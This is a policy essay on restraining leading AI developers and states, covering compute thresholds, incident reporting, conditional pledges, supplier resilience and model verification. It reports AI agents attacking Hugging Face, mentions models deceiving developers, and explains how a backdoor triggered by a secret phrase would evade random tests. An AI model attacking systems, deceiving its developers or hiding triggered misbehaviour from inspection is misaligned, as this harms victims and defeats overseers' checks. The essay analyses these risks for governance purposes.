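The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Developers whose models exceed it must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

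Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. Suppose training a model with some dangerous skill takes 2 × 10²⁶ calculations today, and better methods halve that number every year. California's law would cover the model now, but in two years a developer could train an equally dangerous one with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations and stay below the law's threshold.

Tests of a model's abilities can trigger safeguards without proof that the model is dangerous, but their value as a check depends on who runs them. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a level of biological weapons knowledge defined in the company's own policy. But Anthropic wrote the policy and ran the tests, and it could change both.

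The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a weakness in incident reporting. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and only on 20 July found evidence that its own agents were responsible (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident has no effect until the developer notices it. California's law also counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, though a separate clause covers some models that deceive their developers. A better rule would require developers to monitor their agents, and would also let victims report incidents.

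Legislators can change or delay even an automatic duty, as the EU did when it postponed its rules for high-risk AI shortly before they were due to apply.

### Promises that wait for others

AI developers, like regulators, have trouble acting alone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that no company thought it could slow down by itself.

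The statement showed employees how many of their colleagues were worried, but it didn't commit anyone to anything. A conditional pledge would go further by committing signers to act once enough people had signed. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 engineers would refuse to build soldiers loyal only to a president if at least 200 colleagues also refused, but none of them will refuse first. If a pledge takes effect only when 250 people have signed, all 300 can sign without risking their jobs, and the pledge takes effect. A pledge that required 400 signatures would fail because only 300 engineers are willing to refuse.

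Governments have also written treaties that take effect only once enough states join. The Paris Agreement needed at least 55 parties to join, together producing at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. It came into force in November 2016, less than a year after governments adopted it. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests needs 44 named states to ratify it, including the United States and China, and has never come into force. A treaty meant to restrain the strongest states shouldn't give each of them a veto over when it takes effect. The middle-power agreement avoids this by counting only shares of the world's output and population.

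A good starting rule doesn't keep members from leaving later, however. The United States has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement twice.

### Practising without the system

An institution can switch off an AI system only if it can cope without it. In the earlier example, an office expected 10 units of harm from a faulty system but kept it running, because by then shutting it down would have caused 20. If regular practice at working without the system had kept the harm from a shutdown at 8, the office would have switched it off.

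Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to have tested plans for leaving technology suppliers that support critical functions. Nobody yet knows how well these plans would work if many banks had to leave the same supplier at once. People also need to practice working without the technology. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, then brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt GPS.

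In April 2025, the White House budget office told American agencies to avoid getting locked in to one AI supplier, for instance by making sure they could move their data elsewhere. The president's order to drop Anthropic in February 2026 tested whether they could leave a supplier. Some could do so far more easily than others, since the Pentagon got six months to do it.

A second supplier helps less if the same event can stop both. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. If the risks are independent, a customer has a 0.25% chance of losing both. If the risk of a government order that would stop both accounts for 4 of those 5 percentage points, the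 chance is just over 4%. A foreign ministry worried that Washington might cut off its access would get more protection from a weaker model on its own computers than from a subscription to a second American one.

### Leaders that accept limits

Leaders sometimes limit themselves voluntarily. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) examines what a state does when winning a major war suddenly leaves it far more powerful than the others. It can dominate them, withdraw and leave them to their disputes, or create institutions that restrict everyone, including itself. Ikenberry calls this last choice strategic restraint.

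The leading state gives up some immediate gains, and in return weaker states agree to an order that suits it and may outlast its advantage. Weaker states accept this arrangement because it makes the leader less likely to dominate or abandon them. A state can also accept losing one dispute, because the winner can't use the result to take everything.

Ikenberry compares three settlements. In 1815 a proposed general security guarantee failed, mainly because governments like the Russian tsar's couldn't make binding commitments. In 1919 a deal was within reach, but Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and disagreements among the allies helped ruin it. After 1945 the United States had a much larger lead, and other democracies were eager to restrain it. The United States led the creation of the United Nations, NATO and the main international financial institutions. He argues that democracies can make binding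 commitments more easily because foreigners can see how they reach decisions and have a chance to influence them.

His evidence includes the calm after the Cold War, when America's allies didn't unite against it even though the Soviet threat had gone, but they may have been too weak to do so. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) puts the United States at about 66% of military spending among the major powers in 2006. Fiammenghi's absolute security threshold would predict the same calm even if the leading state showed no restraint. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised the book but doubted that institutions bind powerful states.

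A new government can also stop honouring the limits. *The Rules-Based International Order* points out that even in his first term, President Trump did not think defending the postwar order was America's job.

A developer or state that leads in AI may have less reason to accept limits than the United States had in 1945. Suppose a leader can take 70% of the gains from cooperation this decade by dominating, but expects its rivals to recover and cut its share to 40% in the next. Sharing power under fixed rules would give it 60% in both. Over the two decades, the rules are worth 120 points to the leader and domination is worth 110. But if the leader expects its share under domination to rise to 90% in the second decade, domination is worth 160. A leader that expects AI to keep increasing its lead expects the second outcome, so others should seek binding limits while it still doubts that it will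 win.

### Published rules and systems that refuse

An AI developer can try to bind itself by publishing the rules its models should follow. Under the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Outsiders can compare Claude's behaviour with this text and complain if the two differ. However, the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company has trained some specialised models that don't fully fit it. Forethought wants middle powers to demand to see the rules for the US government's AI systems, which matter most for those countries' security.

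Checking that a model follows its rules is much harder than reading the rules. A model that broke a rule in one situation out of 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. If somebody had trained the model to misbehave only when given a secret phrase, random tests would almost certainly not reveal the misbehavior. An inspector would also need to know that the model in use was the one that passed the tests.

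In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that ordinary arms control won't work well for AI, because civilian and military systems are often identical. Inspectors could tell them apart only if states let them see military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" that makes military AI recognisable, for example through special hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing markets. This would help inspectors find military systems, but wouldn't reveal whom those systems obeyed.

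Even a perfect inspection of the model might not be enough, because a government could change or replace it afterwards. Forethought compares verifying a permanent safeguard to predicting who would win a civil war, because it means judging whether any combination of people and other AI systems could defeat the safeguard.

A more modest version may be worth having, in which an AI system refuses to help with a coup but still lets people switch it off and correct it. A soldier can likewise refuse an order without starting a mutiny. A president could replace such a system, but that would take time and involve engineers who might object or tell a journalist. This protects other countries far less than a system that nobody can overrule, but it lets people fix the system if its idea of a coup turns out to be wrong.

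### The case for siding with a leader

A leader's power can be useful as well as dangerous. According to hegemonic stability theory, a single dominant state can keep order because it has the means and the incentive. *Crisis of the Old Order* describes how the United States provided security and open markets after 1945, and how West Germany and Japan went from enemies to prosperous partners. Several equal powers might each have left that work to the others.

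A clear leader in AI could similarly have time to be careful. A developer six months ahead can spend two months fixing a dangerous fault and still be first, but one with a one-month lead would fall behind. Institutions that resist a leader by helping its competitors catch up may therefore leave it less time for safety. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, argues that competition is already leading companies to cut corners. He also warns that a state might attack first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

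Sarah Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long period in which governments don't know what their rivals have, so a faster and more open race might be safer than a slow one. If she is right, helping the leader finish sooner could reduce the risk of war, but only if other governments can see what it has built, so her argument also supports inspection.

The main difficulty is that a leader doesn't have to use its lead to improve safety. It could use the six months to get further ahead, and its partners would have no way to object if they had given up their checks to join. The good record of the United States after 1945 is also weak evidence about what an unrestricted leader would do, because the country accepted more limits in that period than most dominant powers have.

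Partners often have more influence than outsiders. Britain's institute found dozens of vulnerabilities because developers gave it access. OpenAI says it can verify how the Pentagon uses its models, which Anthropic never could. An institution that refuses all contact with a leading developer may keep its independence but learn very little.

### Joining without giving up oversight

A partner can still oversee the leader it joins if it can inspect what the leader does, object publicly and leave. Real partnerships meet these conditions to different degrees.

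| Partner and leader | Can it inspect? | Can it object publicly? | Can it leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute and American developers | Yes, while the developers and Washington allow it | Yes, but it might lose access | Yes, since the British government funds it |
| METR and the companies in its 2026 pilot | Yes, within agreed limits | Yes, but the companies can remove private information | Yes, since donors fund it, though it uses free access to their models |
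| Amazon and Google, as investors in Anthropic | The terms made public give no right to inspect models for danger | Yes, but it could lower the value of their shares | They can sell their shares, but their supply contracts run for years |
| The United Arab Emirates and the United States | The public terms mention no such right | Yes, but it might lose future chips | With difficulty, once its main AI company becomes American |

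The ability to leave supports the other two. A partner that can't leave will hesitate to complain, and a leader that knows this can ignore the partner's inspections. France and Hungary each belonged to an alliance led by a much stronger country, but only France was free to withdraw. When it left NATO's military command in 1966, the United States moved its troops out and the two countries remained allies. Soviet tanks entered Budapest in 1956 after Hungary tried to leave the Warsaw Pact.

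A partner may not know which position it is in until it tries to use its rights. It can find out without risking much by publishing a critical finding about a minor fault, or by moving one small service to another supplier for a month. If the leader responds with threats, the partner still has time to prepare.
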